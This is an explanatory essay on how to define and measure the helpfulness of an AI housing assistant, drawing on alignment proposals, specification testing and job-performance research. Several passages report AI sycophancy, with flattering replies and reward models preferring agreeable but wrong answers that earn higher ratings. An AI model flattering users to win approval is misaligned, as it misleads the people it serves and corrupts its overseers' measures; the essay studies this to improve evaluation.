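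The problem also affects the charity's reward model, which the developer trained on staff choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on such comparisons can produce useful systems but only partly determines the reward. Testing the finished assistant also has a limit. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) designed a test of whether a robot shares a human's values. They take the human's reward as the ground truth, which the charity doesn't have, and still find that nobody can verify exact alignment by asking only what the robot would do.

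Assistance games are still an attractive way to train assistants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that they remove an incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the person's true reward and not on their feedback. It also lists the need for a model of human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using them. As a definition of helpfulness, an assistance game is incomplete until somebody specifies $P_0$ and $\pi^H$, which requires making the disputed judgments about tenants' wishes and mistakes.

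### A bargaining rule that rewards cruelty

The second definition resembles the charity's own, but covers all of humanity. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do. The AI would do what people would want if they knew what it knows, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better, as far as most of them would then agree. The entry explains the idea partly through the question "What is it to help someone?". If a friend asks for orange juice and there is only lemonade in the fridge, you bring the lemonade, because your friend would ask for it if they could see inside.

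Well-informed people will still disagree about some things, so the proposal needs a rule for combining their wishes. The entry refers to a rule that Bostrom (2009) suggested in *Moral uncertainty* for a different purpose, to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. They believe a lottery will settle the vote, so that an option with 10 percent of the votes has a 10 percent chance of winning, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

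The imagined lottery is meant to protect minorities. Newberry and Ord (2021) worked the idea out in detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They explain that under a simple majority vote, any group with more than half the votes could ignore everyone else. With a lottery, even a large majority has a reason to offer small groups a compromise. This sounds fair when applied to people. Arbital's entry argues that a few people who care strongly about animals could protect them without having to seize control of the AI.

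Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, worked out what the rule would recommend if a few people wanted to hurt everyone else. The thought experiment involves fanatics, heretics and an AI able to inflict almost unlimited suffering. A commenter suggested that a smaller example would make the point more clearly, and ten tenants in one building are enough. (All the numbers are invented.)

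The tenants ask the charity's assistant to choose one plan for dealing with their landlord, using the parliamentary rule. Nine of them want ordinary things, and each values any of the nine's plans at 10. The tenth hates the others and wants the landlord to evict them, which each of the nine values at −1000. If the delegates cannot agree, they expect a lottery in which each tenant has a one in ten chance of dictating the plan. For each of the nine, this fallback is worth

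$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-1000) = -91.$$

Their delegates should therefore accept any deal worth more than −91. Had the tenth tenant merely been indifferent, with a plan worth 0 to the others, the fallback would have been

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9,$$

and they would have refused anything worse than 9. By wanting to hurt the neighbours, the tenth tenant lowers what they will settle for by 100.

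Suppose the tenth tenant values the evictions at 100, the neighbours' own plans at 0, and a lesser plan that moves all nine neighbours into damp basement rooms at 30. The tenth tenant's fallback is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, so the lesser plan is an improvement. The nine value the basement plan at −80, which is better than their fallback of −91, so all ten delegates can gain by voting for it. A skilful negotiator might get the nine a milder plan, since the rule limits how bad the deal can be without fixing the exact terms. But the lottery was never going to take place, and the nine had enough votes to win the real count and get 10 each. By accepting the basement plan to avoid the lottery, they could each end up 90 worse off.

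The example works at any scale. If a share $p$ of the population wants to hurt the rest, and the rest stand to gain $g$ from a good outcome and lose $h$ from the worst one, their fallback is

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,h,$$

which falls below zero when $h/g$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$. With one hostile person in ten, the worst outcome has to be more than 9 times as bad as the good one is good. With one in a hundred, the figure is 99. A very powerful AI could presumably make the worst outcome far worse than that, so a tiny hostile minority would be enough.

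Cederborg traces the proposal to an Arbital entry from 2016, so the flaw went unnoticed for about seven years. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to the entry agreeing that it was "more-than-sufficient reason" to avoid this kind of lottery as the starting point for negotiations. Cederborg and Chi explain that the rule looked safe because it was first used for moral theories. It does little harm there, because nobody is likely to believe in theories that demand suffering for other theories. The same mathematics failed when someone applied it to billions of people, because some of them will want to hurt others.

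Returning to majority voting would revive the original problem. Cederborg and Chi imagine a united 51 percent who would mildly prefer the other 49 percent to suffer as much as possible, and an AI that follows the majority would carry out that wish. Cederborg instead suggests ignoring any preference about a person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. This removes the tenth tenant's threat. But the new rule needs the same kind of test, because a fanatic who sincerely believes that suffering saves souls could claim to be acting out of concern for well-being.

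A definition could go through many repairs like this, which would make the last version hard to trust. Arbital's entry warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first "all of whose remaining flaws were hidden". Cederborg and Chi also think that finding flaws in a target is much easier than showing that it is good. The charity therefore needs some idea of what would count as evidence for a definition.

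### What counts in a definition's favour

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed general criteria for what he called explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one, as scientists did when they replaced "warm" with temperature. An explication can be better or worse in four respects, though it can't be true or false. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, and it should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state general laws or prove theorems. It should also be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

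Assistance games do well on exactness and simplicity, and the result about asking first suggests they are fruitful. Nobody can judge how similar they are to ordinary helping until someone supplies the missing inputs. The parliamentary rule is exact enough for us to calculate that it would put nine people in a basement, but that result is too far from what people mean by help. The charity's definition is simple and close to the ordinary idea, but "well informed" isn't exact because it leaves open how much the tenant must know and who decides.

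The best-known success in defining an informal idea exactly comes from mathematics. In the 1930s, several logicians wanted to define what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Alonzo Church used a notation for building functions out of other functions. Kurt Gödel, developing a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The three definitions look very different, but mathematicians soon proved that they describe the same set of functions. The claim that these are all the functions a person could calculate by rule is now called the Church-Turing thesis.

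Nobody can prove the thesis in the usual way, because one side of it is an informal idea. The agreement between the three definitions is still strong evidence, since definitions with separate faults would be unlikely to produce exactly the same set of functions. They could all share a fault, however, just as five reward models could all score long replies too highly. Church's proposal did not persuade Gödel, who accepted the thesis only after Turing analysed what a person does when calculating, which is to look at a few symbols at a time, write a symbol, and move on.

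The logician Georg Kreisel found a way to get closer to proof. Kreisel's "squeezing argument", from 1967, concerned logical validity, and later writers have tried to build similar arguments for computability. It places an informal idea $I$ between two exact ones. Everything that meets a strict definition $N$ clearly falls under $I$, and everything that falls under $I$ clearly meets a loose definition $W$:

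$$N \subseteq I \subseteq W.$$

If someone then proves that $W \subseteq N$, all three must be the same set. In Kreisel's case, $N$ was the set of statements that a standard system of logic can prove, and $W$ was the set of statements with no mathematical counterexample. Gödel had already proved that everything in $W$ is in $N$.

The charity could try this with helpfulness. $N$ might contain replies that correct a factual error, leave nobody worse off, and have the tenant's approval both before and after an adviser explains the law. $W$ might contain all replies that are acceptable under at least one of the five accounts of help. But almost every interesting reply, including the plain letter accepting the increase, is in $W$ and outside $N$, and no theorem closes this gap.

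Rival definitions have not converged either. The five accounts of help recommend different replies to the same tenant, so they cannot be proved equivalent. Rules for acting under moral uncertainty also disagree, even though philosophers have made them fairly exact. Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who is choosing dinner and divides her belief among four moral views. She gives 40 percent to a view on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pork pie. If she follows the view she finds most likely, she should order the pie. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she should order linguine with clams, which has a 50 percent chance of being permissible. If she weighs how much is at stake on each view, she should probably order lentil curry. Newberry and Ord suspect that all these rules might fit into one parliamentary framework, but they also show that some versions of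 the parliament differ from any version of the weighing rule.

One reason to expect this difference from the 1930s is that people then already agreed on which procedures counted as calculating by rule, even while they argued about the definition of calculation. People who argue about help disagree about particular cases, often because they disagree about when it is right to override someone. If two definitions of helpfulness turned out to be equivalent, that would be worth knowing, but the charity would first have to check that they hadn't both left out the disputed cases.

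### Testing a specification when only the user knows what is right

Software engineers face a smaller version of the problem whenever they write a formal specification, a precise statement of what a program should do. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, observes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Lahiri recommends testing whether a specification is sound (accepts correct results) and complete (rejects incorrect ones) before anyone writes the program.

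Both tests start from examples that the user has approved, each with an input $i$ and a correct output $o$. A sound specification accepts every approved pair. To test completeness, the engineer alters each correct output into a wrong one, $o'$, and counts how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{altered outputs rejected}}{\text{altered outputs tried}}.$$

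One of Lahiri's examples is a specification, written by an AI model, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it because it didn't require the result to include every shared element. Automated tests caught this, and across the whole evaluation they found three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two that were self-contradictory because of copying errors.

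The charity could make the same mistake. If it defined a helpful reply as one that "contains nothing a well-informed tenant would object to", a blank reply would pass. To look for such gaps, staff could collect 20 replies that tenants had endorsed after learning the law, and make five damaged copies of each, for example by deleting the explanation or giving the wrong notice period. Suppose, using invented figures, that two people applying the definition accepted 19 of the originals but rejected only 60 of the 100 damaged copies. The definition would then be nearly sound but far from complete.

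Engineers can also save the user's time by asking only about cases where plausible readings differ. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For the shared-elements task, it might ask whether a 2 that occurs twice in both lists should appear twice in the result. In a study, 15 professional developers went from correctly judging 40 percent of AI-written code to 84 percent. In the charity example, plausible readings differ on the tenant who knows the notice rule and wants to accept anyway.

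The method has limits even in software. The damaged outputs have to resemble mistakes that people or AI systems really make, and a specification can pass every approved example while rejecting a valid output that nobody thought to include. Helpfulness is harder to test this way because people may not be able to judge the examples unaided. A programmer who sees the result for two short lists usually knows at once whether it is what they meant, but a tenant comparing two replies may not know which one they want until someone has explained the law.

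### Whether intuition is a hidden criterion

All these tests end with someone judging that a result is unacceptable. A critic can object that the charity's criterion has been its staff's intuitions about cases all along, and that it has never validated them. The definition seems unnecessary if those intuitions are reliable, but if they aren't, it may have failed an unreliable test.

Intuitions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people described their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Some judgments also depend on what a person already wants. Cederborg concedes that someone who hates all humans would see nothing wrong with the parliamentary rule, so someone could accept even that result.

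The usual reply is the method the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. We start with judgments about particular cases and with general principles, and where they conflict we revise whichever has less support, going back and forth until they fit together. A judgment about a case can therefore be revised, unlike a criterion in the strict sense, which stays fixed while people check other measures against it. For example, a staff member may at first feel sure that the assistant should simply write the letter, then give up that view on realising that the tenant would be furious to learn about the notice rule a month later. The judgment against the basement plan is much harder to give up, because it fits with nearly everything else people believe about help, including all five accounts of it.

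This answers the objection that the intuitions are an unexamined standard, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. Armstrong and Mindermann list reflective equilibrium among the "underdefined and disputed" proposals for finding out what people really want. A group of tenants' advisers and a group of landlords might each reach a stable set of views and still disagree about the letter. The charity can at least make the process visible by having its staff write down their judgment of each case before they work out what the definition recommends, include people who are likely to disagree, and record which judgments they later changed and why. Others can then check whether the staff changed only the judgments that conflicted with a definition they already liked.

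## Choosing criteria: lessons from measuring job performance

A reward model's scores could match all six of the charity's predictions, and staff could still be unsure whether high-scoring replies help tenants. The obvious next step is to compare the scores with evidence from real tenants, such as a thumbs-up, a withdrawn rent increase or a grateful phone call a month later. Whichever measure the charity picks becomes its criterion, and the charity has no higher standard for choosing among them.

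Employers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A psychologist who designs a hiring test wants to show that people who score well on it go on to do the job well, which requires a measure of job performance. Psychologists found such a measure so hard to find that they call the difficulty "the criterion problem".

### Tests that predicted training but not combat

Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, dates personnel research to the early twentieth century, when employers wanted to reduce accidents and very high staff turnover. The criterion was obvious, because a test was useful if the people it selected had fewer accidents or stayed longer. Psychologists later wanted to predict how good someone would be at a job, for which the right criterion was much less obvious. They mostly used training grades and supervisors' ratings, which employers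 already had or could easily get.

The 1926 textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* calls ratings "the least dependable of criteria" and recommends them only when management can't supply anything better. Ratings nevertheless became the most common criterion outside the military.

The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) describes how much could depend on the choice during the Second World War. The US Army Air Forces planned to train 30,000 pilots a year, although about 61 percent of air cadets had failed flight training between 1926 and 1935. Psychologists developed a set of selection tests and checked them by sending 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. Nobody in the lowest of the nine score bands completed the training, while about 76 percent of those in the highest band did.

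Captain John Jenkins, who led the Navy's aviation psychologists, wanted to know whether such tests also identified good combat pilots. His team asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to each name two men they would be glad to fly beside and two they would not want beside them. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree. The Army Air Forces reached the same conclusion in a study that used several other measures of combat performance.

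The tests were still worth having, because failed trainees were expensive. They may also have predicted combat performance better than the results suggest. The men who reached combat had already passed selection and training, and it is harder to find a correlation among people who all did fairly well. The nominations may also have reflected popularity as well as skill. But anyone who had looked only at the training results would have felt confident that the tests predicted combat performance, without any evidence that they did.

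Jenkins remarked in 1946 that between 1920 and 1940 psychologists had published hundreds of articles on building tests but almost nothing on the criteria those tests were supposed to predict.

### Ultimate, intermediate and immediate criteria

*Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947) presents the lessons that the Army Air Forces' psychologists drew, and sorts criteria by how close they come to the final goal. The ultimate criterion is the full outcome that the work is for, and there is no further standard to judge it by. For aircrew it was performance in combat, which had several parts, since a bombardier had to fire a gun as well as drop bombs. An immediate criterion is the first measure to become available, such as whether a trainee passes preflight school. Intermediate criteria become available later, and include results from advanced training and ratings by officers in the combat zone.

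A combat officer's rating is an intermediate criterion because, as Thorndike explains, the air force ultimately cared how well a man performed, and his superiors' rating of him was only evidence of that. Likewise, for the charity, a tenant's thumbs-up is an immediate criterion and the tenant's opinion a month later is an intermediate one. The ultimate criterion is whether the reply served the tenant's informed wishes, and even a very thoughtful opinion is only evidence of that.

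People can choose an ultimate criterion only by reasoning about what the work is for, which Thorndike says may take "prolonged and agonizing soul-searching". Once they agree, researchers can sometimes follow a small group to the final outcome and keep whichever early measures predicted it best. This was rarely possible during the war, because combat records came late and were incomplete, so the psychologists compared intermediate criteria with one another. Agreement between two criteria gave each some support, but it was often unclear which one was the test of the other. Some observers thought one gunnery sighting test was as close to combat firing as almost anything in training, and Thorndike considered it futile to "validate" such a test against training grades.

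An immediate criterion can be enough to show failure but not success. A man who fails primary training will never become a combat pilot, but passing doesn't show that he will be a good one. Similarly, staff can mark down a reply with the wrong notice period the same day, but a correct notice period doesn't show that the reply helped.

Thorndike considered a criterion's most important quality to be its relevance, or how well what it actually measures serves the purpose of measuring it. An unreliable criterion makes every relationship look weaker than it is, but researchers can compensate by studying more people. They can't compensate for irrelevance that way. Thorndike's example is a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school well but is useless for selecting combat gunners. This can happen when the grades depend partly on skill with words and the test predicts only that part.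 Similarly, a reward model that favours formal legal prose might predict the ratings of legally trained staff very well and have no relationship to what tenants want.

### Deficiency and contamination

In 1950 the psychologists Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor classified the ways a criterion can go wrong. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists four.

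Criterion deficiency means the measured criterion leaves out something the ultimate one contains. A thumbs-up that a tenant clicks within a minute, for example, cannot reflect what happens when the higher rent falls due. Criterion contamination means the measured criterion includes something the ultimate one does not, such as the tenant's pleasure at being praised. The other two faults are unequal scale units and improper weighting. Going from one star to two may matter more than going from four to five, and a charity that combines politeness and accuracy scores has to decide how much each should count.

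One measure can easily have several of these faults. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) gives the example of military training grades, which came largely from written tests. The grades may have depended more on verbal ability than the job did, and they may not have measured how well trainees handled equipment.

How much harm a fault does depends on what the criterion is used to compare. Brogden and Taylor argue, and Gottfredson and the National Research Council repeat, that contamination is most serious when it correlates with the scores being tested. Suppose tenants give lower ratings on rainy days. Rain has nothing to do with which replies a reward model prefers, so it only adds noise to the ratings. This lowers every model's correlation with the ratings in the same proportion, so the best model still ranks first. Flattery that raises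 ratings does more damage, because a reward model can favour it too.

### How the worse model can look better

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Let $T$ be how helpful a reply truly is and $F$ how much it flatters the tenant, and suppose the two are independent. The charity can't observe $T$. It has a tenant rating, $R$, and two reward models, $A$ and $B$, and wants to keep the model that agrees better with the rating. With every quantity scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, suppose that

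$$R = 0.6\,T + 0.5\,F + e_R,$$
$$A = 0.7\,T + e_A,$$
$$B = 0.5\,T + 0.6\,F + e_B,$$

where each $e$ is noise unrelated to anything else. Because $T$ and $F$ are independent, each number in front of them is also a correlation. Model $A$ correlates 0.7 with true helpfulness and ignores flattery. Model $B$ correlates only 0.5 with true helpfulness and 0.6 with flattery. To find how well each model agrees with the rating, we multiply the matching numbers and add:

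$$\text{corr}(A,R) = 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.42,$$
$$\text{corr}(B,R) = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.60.$$

The charity would choose $B$, the worse model. Half of $B$'s agreement with the rating comes from the flattery they share.

Collecting more ratings would only make the charity more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose it averages so many tenants' ratings of each reply that the noise $e_R$ disappears. This divides both correlations by $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.5^2}$, about 0.78, so they rise to 0.54 for $A$ and 0.77 for $B$. The rating is now more reliable, but the gap in favour of the worse model has grown.

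It doesn't take much flattery to reverse the order. If the rating correlates $t$ with helpfulness and $f$ with flattery, $B$ comes out ahead when

$$0.5\,t + 0.6\,f > 0.7\,t, \qquad \text{that is, when } f > \tfrac{1}{3}t.$$

So a rating that depends three times as heavily on helpfulness as on flattery is already on the borderline.

The charity can do something about this if it suspects flattery and can measure it. The correlation between a model and the rating among replies that flatter equally is

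$$r_{AR \cdot F} = \frac{r_{AR} - r_{AF}\, r_{RF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AF}^2)(1 - r_{RF}^2)}}.$$

This gives 0.48 for $A$ and 0.43 for $B$, which restores the correct order. The correction works only for contaminants that someone has thought of. If staff had controlled for length instead, and length were unrelated to flattery, $B$ would still have scored higher.

### Whether people really rate flattery higher

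The numbers in the example are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. Those who dealt with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Willingness to repair a relationship is an imperfect measure of help too, since someone who has been treated badly may be right not to apologise. Still, a developer with only the quality ratings would not have known about the effect on people's relationships.

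Reward models can have the same weakness as the people whose choices they learn from. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that both people and the reward models tested sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user's mistaken view over a correct one. $B$ looks good when the rating and the reward model share a contaminant like this.

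People can also misjudge effects that can be measured objectively, such as time saved. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. If METR had relied on the developers' own estimates, it would have wrongly concluded that AI sped them up.

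That slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In February 2026 METR published newer estimates, in which developers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in the first trial. However, many developers now disliked working without AI, and some refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The measured times were therefore deficient, because they left out some of the work for which developers most wanted AI.

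Counting what people produce can also mislead if the count comes too early in the process. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. A company that used coding activity as its criterion could have estimated the benefit at six times the figure it would have got from counting releases. Releases aren't the ultimate criterion either, since one release may contain much more than another and some of the extra code may lead to releases later. The number of letters the charity's assistant drafts is like coding activity, and it could rise a great deal without any tenant being better off.

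### Sixteen ways to measure a soldier's work

Every criterion has faults, so one response is to collect several and see how they relate. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992), a review of 75 years of research, describes a shift in this direction. Psychologists had concentrated on "brute prediction", but they increasingly called for validating the criteria themselves and recognised that different people value different things in a worker.

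The largest attempt was the US military's Job Performance Measurement Project in the 1980s. Earlier studies had checked the armed forces' aptitude test against training results, and the project set out to check it against job performance. According to Gottfredson, its researchers developed at least 16 kinds of measure. Seven concerned specific tasks and included hands-on tests and computer simulations. The other nine were ratings by three kinds of rater at three levels of detail.

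The project treated the hands-on tests as the benchmark. Soldiers did actual job tasks, such as finding their way across country or firing a rifle, while an examiner scored them. The National Research Council reports how closely cheaper measures agreed with these tests.

| Cheaper measure | Where the services compared it | Correlation with hands-on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Interview in which people explain how they would do a task | Three Air Force jobs | 0.54 to 0.81 |
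| Written test of job knowledge | Nine Army jobs | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| Written test of what the training course taught | Nine Army jobs | 0.14 to 0.58 |
| Ratings of performance on the specific job | Nine Army jobs | 0.18 to 0.28 |

Ratings, the usual criterion in civilian research, agreed least with the benchmark in the Army jobs. One possible reason is that raters disagree with each other. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found an average correlation of 0.65 between two supervisors' ratings of the same people, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* puts earlier estimates lower, at around 0.52. Even at 0.65, about a third of the variation in one supervisor's ratings would not reappear in another's.

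Noise of this kind is not enough to explain the Army's results. To estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error, psychologists divide it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}.$$

As a rough illustration, if the reliability is 0.65 for the ratings and 0.72 for the hands-on test (the National Research Council's figure for one Navy job), correcting for measurement error raises the highest of the Army's correlations from 0.28 to 0.41. Two measures of the same thing would have a corrected correlation of 1.

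Research on civilian jobs supports the same conclusion. Bommer and colleagues, in *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (1995), combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.39 between ratings and objective measures such as output, after correcting for measurement error. The two therefore share only about 15 percent of their variation. The choice between them can change which hiring tests look useful. Among salespeople, for example, tests of general cognitive ability correlate 0.40 with ratings of performance but only 0.04 with sales.

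The ratings may not be at fault. The Army's researchers found signs that ratings reflect effort, leadership and discipline, which the Army cares about but a hands-on test leaves out. Sales figures depend on the territory as well as the salesperson. When two criteria have a low correlation, they measure different things, and the charity has to work out which of those things it wants.

High correlations need the same care. The armed forces' aptitude test and job knowledge test were both written. People who are good at written tests will tend to do well on both, so the National Research Council warns that the correlation between the two tests may be partly spurious. The charity would face the same risk if it checked its reward model against an LLM judge (a language model instructed to rate replies). Both might give fluent text higher scores because of how language models are trained.

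Even the benchmark depended on judgment, since its weights came from experts' views of how important each task was. For Marine riflemen, basic infantry tasks counted for 60 percent of the overall hands-on score, live rifle fire for 25 percent and some more advanced tasks for 15 percent. Aptitude test scores correlated 0.51 with navigating across country but only 0.13 with live fire. If the Marines had given more weight to navigation and less to shooting, the aptitude test would have looked like a better predictor of performance, even with no change in what the riflemen did.

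### Why relevance is the hard part

Gottfredson explains that an employer who adopts a measure of performance makes two claims. The first, about construct validity, is that the measure reflects a particular kind of performance, such as technical skill. The second, about relevance, is that this kind of performance serves the organisation's goals.

Employers can sometimes avoid the question of construct validity. If scores on a puzzle test predict how many parts workers will make next year, a factory can use the test without knowing which ability it measures. But this works only if the factory can measure the outcome it wants. To check in the same way whether the output count is itself a good criterion, the factory would have to correlate it with the success of the whole organisation, and Gottfredson notes that nobody had a measure of that success with which to compute the correlation.

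The employer must then reach the same conclusion by argument, establishing what kind of performance the measure reflects and giving reasons to think that this kind of performance helps the organisation. Gottfredson concludes that construct validity, which was optional while the correlation was available, becomes "absolutely essential" without it. The charity is in the same position, since it can't correlate anything with tenants' fully informed wishes.

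The remaining problem is relevance, which Gottfredson considers the main source of the criterion problem. Even a reward model that tracks informed wishes perfectly may not serve the charity's purpose. Suppose the trustees founded the charity to prevent homelessness. A tenant who knows the notice rule may still want to accept a rent they can't afford for long. A reply that helps them do so could score well on a valid measure of informed wishes but work against the trustees' goal. Gottfredson, citing earlier researchers, observes that organisations often negotiate what counts as good performance because they seldom know which kinds of performance will further their goals. The charity's trustees, advisers and tenants may have to do the same.

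Careful sampling can make a measure look relevant when nobody has shown that it is. Job analysts typically list a job's tasks, ask experts how frequent and important each one is, and build a test from a sample. This is good practice, but the experts rate only tasks within limits the researcher has set. Analysts sometimes drop the rarest tasks before asking experts how important they are. Gottfredson points out that the resulting tests will represent routine jobs better than jobs full of surprises, such as infantry combat. If the charity tested its reward model on the 500 most typical messages, most might be about repairs and deposits. The test could easily leave out a message from a tenant whose landlord is changing the locks tonight, for whom a good reply matters most.

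Results such as evictions prevented are an imperfect measure of the assistant's helpfulness, because they also depend on other things. *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance* (Campbell and Wiernik, 2015) defines performance as what people do that contributes to the organisation's goals, and separates it from such outcomes. A landlord may drop a rent increase because a buyer has appeared for the building, and another may evict a tenant who received perfect advice. With enough cases, such accidents average out if they affect the replies under comparison equally. They won't if, for example, the charity sends its hardest cases to one version of the assistant.

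### Six criteria for the housing assistant

The charity has at least six candidates. The table compares each with the charity's chosen ultimate criterion, the tenant's informed wishes. If the charity had chosen welfare instead, some entries would change. For example, the table would no longer list the tenant's right to make a bad decision as something that a measure of welfare leaves out.

| Criterion | Deficiency: what it leaves out | Contamination: what else affects it | Cost |
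|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from the tenant | Anything the tenant learns later, and the views of tenants who never click | Flattery, a friendly tone, relief at getting the letter | Almost nothing |
| Staff member's choice between two replies | Whether either reply is good enough, and what this tenant wants | Length, polish, the staff member's tiredness | A few minutes of staff time per pair |
| Experienced adviser's marks against a written rubric | Anything missing from the rubric, including the tenant's own priorities | Professional caution, a taste for legal language | Skilled time for every reply, and for keeping the rubric up to date |
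| Task outcome, such as whether the landlord delays the increase | Whether the tenant wanted a dispute, and what it did to relations with the landlord | The landlord's temperament, the tenant's persistence | Weeks of follow-up |
| Tenant's verdict a month later, after an adviser has explained the law | Effects that take longer than a month, and tenants who can't be reached | Luck in how things turned out, hindsight, the adviser's own opinions | An adviser's call to each tenant |
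| Tenant's welfare after a year, such as arrears, housing and health | The tenant's right to decide, and aims that these measures don't cover | Illness, job loss, changes in local rents | A long study of many tenants, who must agree to share private information |

The criteria that are easiest to collect tend to miss what happens later, but later criteria are contaminated by other influences. A year after the reply, so many other things affect a tenant's finances that the charity would need a very large study to see any effect of the assistant's wording. The verdict after a month looks like the best compromise for this definition, because it is the only one of the six criteria that comes from informed tenants.

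Informed verdicts are too expensive to collect for every reply, so the charity could use Thorndike's procedure with a small group. Suppose it follows 200 tenants and collects thumbs-up ratings, rubric marks and informed verdicts from the whole group. If the rubric correlates 0.5 with the verdicts and the thumbs-up ratings only 0.1 (all invented figures), the charity has a reason to use the rubric for routine checks and little reason to collect thumbs-up ratings. It should still check that the rubric and the verdicts don't share a contaminant, since the same advisers might write the rubric and explain the law to tenants. It should also repeat the comparison from time to time, because ratings can change once they carry consequences.

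Gottfredson adds that a measure has to be acceptable to the people it affects. Tenants may distrust a score that landlords helped to design, and advisers may resent a rubric that contradicts their training. Neither reaction shows the measure is invalid, and people may accept a poor measure because it looks fair. But if tenants stop answering the charity's calls, the charity loses its best criterion.

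The Army's research suggests that the charity should keep its criteria separate instead of combining them into one number. Campbell and Wiernik describe Project A, the Army's large study of selection and performance, which developed more than 100 indicators of performance for each job and collected data on two groups of 10,000 soldiers. The researchers needed five factors to describe new soldiers' performance well enough, including technical performance, effort and personal discipline. A total score would hide the difference when a soldier was strong on one factor and weak on another.

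A total could hide something similar about a reward model. Suppose two models have equal totals, but one does well against the rubric and poorly against the informed verdicts, while the other does the reverse. The first may have learned to please advisers, and the second may be giving legally doubtful answers that happened to turn out well. These problems need quite different fixes, so the charity should report each criterion separately. It should combine them only when it has to choose between models, using weights written down beforehand.

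## Checking that human judgments of helpfulness are stable and mean the same thing

Four of the charity's six criteria are people's opinions: the tenant's thumbs-up, the staff member's choice, the adviser's marks and the tenant's verdict a month later. The developer also trained the reward model on staff choices. If a staff member would choose differently on another day, or means something different by "helpful" than a colleague does, every comparison that uses those choices is affected. The charity should therefore test these opinions before relying on them.

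### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have studied this problem since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, people's earlier answers barely predicted their later ones. Many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

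People also form preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. "90 percent survival" and "10 percent mortality" describe the same treatment, but people choose differently depending on which they read. A staff member might prefer the polite letter when thinking about what the tenant asked for, but the explanation of the notice rule when thinking about what the tenant needs.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to the ratings that developers use to train AI. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training with a reward model.) The paper argues that non-attitudes contain no information about what people value, whereas constructed preferences contain some. For example, if someone prefers reply A to reply B in three contexts out of four, a developer can reasonably train on that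 as a weak preference.

### Four checks

| Check | What the charity does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same item repeated | Shows a staff member the same pair of replies some weeks later | No settled opinion, or inattention |
| Same item reworded | Asks "Which reply is more helpful?" and later "Which reply helps the tenant more?" | A preference constructed from the wording |
| Order reversed | Swaps the left and right replies | A habit of picking one side, often from haste |
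| Same label compared across groups | Compares how advisers, tenants and office staff use "helpful" | Groups that mean different things by the word |

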